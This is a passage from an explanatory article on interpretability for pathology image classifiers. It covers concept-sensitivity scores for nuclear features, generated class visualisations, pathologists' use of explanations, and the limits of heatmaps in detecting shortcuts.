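After scaling v to length 1, they calculate how quickly the network's output f changes in that direction:

S = v·∂f/∂Φ(x)

In the three-region network, the tumour score is 2·h1 − h2, so its gradient with respect to the hidden units is (2, −1). Suppose that larger nuclei shift the hidden units in the direction (0.6, 0.8) and coarser texture shifts them in the direction (0.8, −0.6). The score's sensitivity is then 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4 to size and 1.6 + 0.6 = 2.2 to texture. A heatmap couldn't separate these features because they belong to the same nuclei.

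To get a score for a whole class, Graziani and colleagues divide the average sensitivity by its standard deviation. They multiply the result by R², which measures how well the regression predicts the feature, and scale the scores so that the largest absolute value is 1. They also report the share of images with a positive sensitivity.

They applied the test to a ResNet-101 trained on more than 40,000 tiles from slides of breast-cancer patients, which detected tumour with 92% accuracy. To measure the features, they used 300 tiles of breast tissue with hand-drawn outlines of the nuclei:

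| Feature of the nuclei | What it measures | Relevance to tumour | Positive sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Size | 0.10 | 34% |
| Contrast | Differences between neighbouring pixels | 0.27 | 72% |
| Angular second moment | Uniformity of texture | −0.53 | 5% |
| Correlation | How closely neighbouring pixels vary together | −1 | 1% |

A more uniform texture made the network less likely to predict tumour, which makes sense because pathologists consider irregular texture a sign of cancer. The size of the nuclei had little effect, although pathologists consider that too. The network did encode size, since the regression for area had an R² of 0.60 in a late layer, compared with 0.63 to 0.70 for the texture features. So the network apparently used one of the pathologists' features much more than another, even though both are found in the same place.

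This test also has weaknesses. If tiles with an irregular texture also tend to be darker, the direction for texture will partly represent darkness, and a network that uses only darkness will seem to use texture. The sensitivity is a gradient, so it is zero wherever the output is flat. The test also covers only features that someone has thought of and can measure. Graziani and colleagues had to drop the elongation of nuclei because the regression couldn't predict it reliably from the activations.

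Generated images may reveal features that nobody has listed. In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) used UNI, a pathology vision transformer, with an added classification layer. For each class, they optimised an image to maximise the class score, much as Simonyan and colleagues did in 2013. They also created activation atlases, which are collections of images that reproduce the average activations of groups of similar tiles.

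People still have to interpret these images. Four pathologists assigned real and generated images to nine types of colorectal tissue. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means complete agreement, was 0.75 for real tiles, 0.58 for atlas images and 0.31 for images optimised for a class. For atlas images of cancer subtypes, it was 0.11. Low agreement doesn't necessarily mean the network has learned unfamiliar features, because the generated images may be hard to read. Gustav and colleagues don't treat agreement between pathologists as validation of the model.

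### How pathologists use explanations

Evans, Retzlaff and colleagues (2022) describe *The Explainability Paradox* as the first mixed-methods study of how users in digital pathology interact with AI explanations. They studied saliency maps, concept attribution, prototypes (typical examples), counterfactuals (changed images that would get a different answer) and trust scores, using the example task of quantifying Ki-67, a marker of dividing cells. Pathologists clearly preferred visual explanations. Evans and colleagues also report dilemmas for developers and propose principles for safer designs.

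A preference for visual explanations doesn't show that they help pathologists notice errors. In the Sharp-LIME experiment, two of five experts said the maps increased their confidence in the model, although most of the ranking changed with the random seed. This suggests a risk of false reassurance. To measure it, researchers could show pathologists incorrect predictions with and without plausible heatmaps, and count how many they accept in each case.

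The risk may be greater when the network misses a tumour. At the third hospital, the network that measures darkness would produce a blank map for the tumour cells, just as it would for healthy tissue, so a pathologist who relied on the map would have no reason to look again.

Innani and colleagues cite Ghassemi and colleagues' argument that current explanations often give false hope when applied to individual patients, and call for more user studies of how pathologists use explanations in diagnosis.

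### Finding faults without certifying the reasoning

Heatmaps can still help researchers find faults. Innani and colleagues consider them valuable for exploring and debugging models, but not sufficient for clinical use or regulatory approval. If a map highlights a coloured square in the corner of a tile, or a spoon for the class "chocolate sauce", researchers have something specific to test. They learn much less from a map that highlights tumour cells, because the model could still have faults that the map doesn't reveal.

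Suppose that, before seeing any heatmaps, we think there is a 70% chance that a network uses sound features. We give a 15% chance to a stain shortcut inside the tumour cells and a 15% chance to a background cue. Suppose also that the map lands on the tumour with 90% probability if the network uses sound features or the stain shortcut, but only 10% if it uses a background cue. The probabilities then change as follows:

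| What the network uses | Before | Map on the tumour | Map elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound features | 70% | 81% | 32% |
| Stain colour in the tumour cells | 15% | 17% | 7% |
| Background cue | 15% | 2% | 61% |

If the map highlights the tumour, the network is very unlikely to be using a background cue, but the probability that it uses the stain shortcut rises slightly. If the map highlights somewhere else, a background cue is the most likely explanation, though the network still has a 32% chance of using sound features. These numbers are invented, but whatever their values, a match cannot distinguish sound features from the stain shortcut if both are equally likely to produce it.

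Clinical approval may not require proof that the network reasons like a pathologist. Innani and colleagues describe a consensus on AI-based biomarkers from 37 experts convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology. The experts treated performance and generalisation as essential, but explainability only as recommended. This reflects the view that success in clinical trials can justify using a reproducible tool even if nobody can explain each prediction. Innani and colleagues themselves hold that explanations aren't always necessary but contribute to trust, especially when a tool is new or the stakes are high. A trial at all three hospitals would have exposed the flaw in the network that measures only darkness, even though its heatmaps at the first hospital were perfect.
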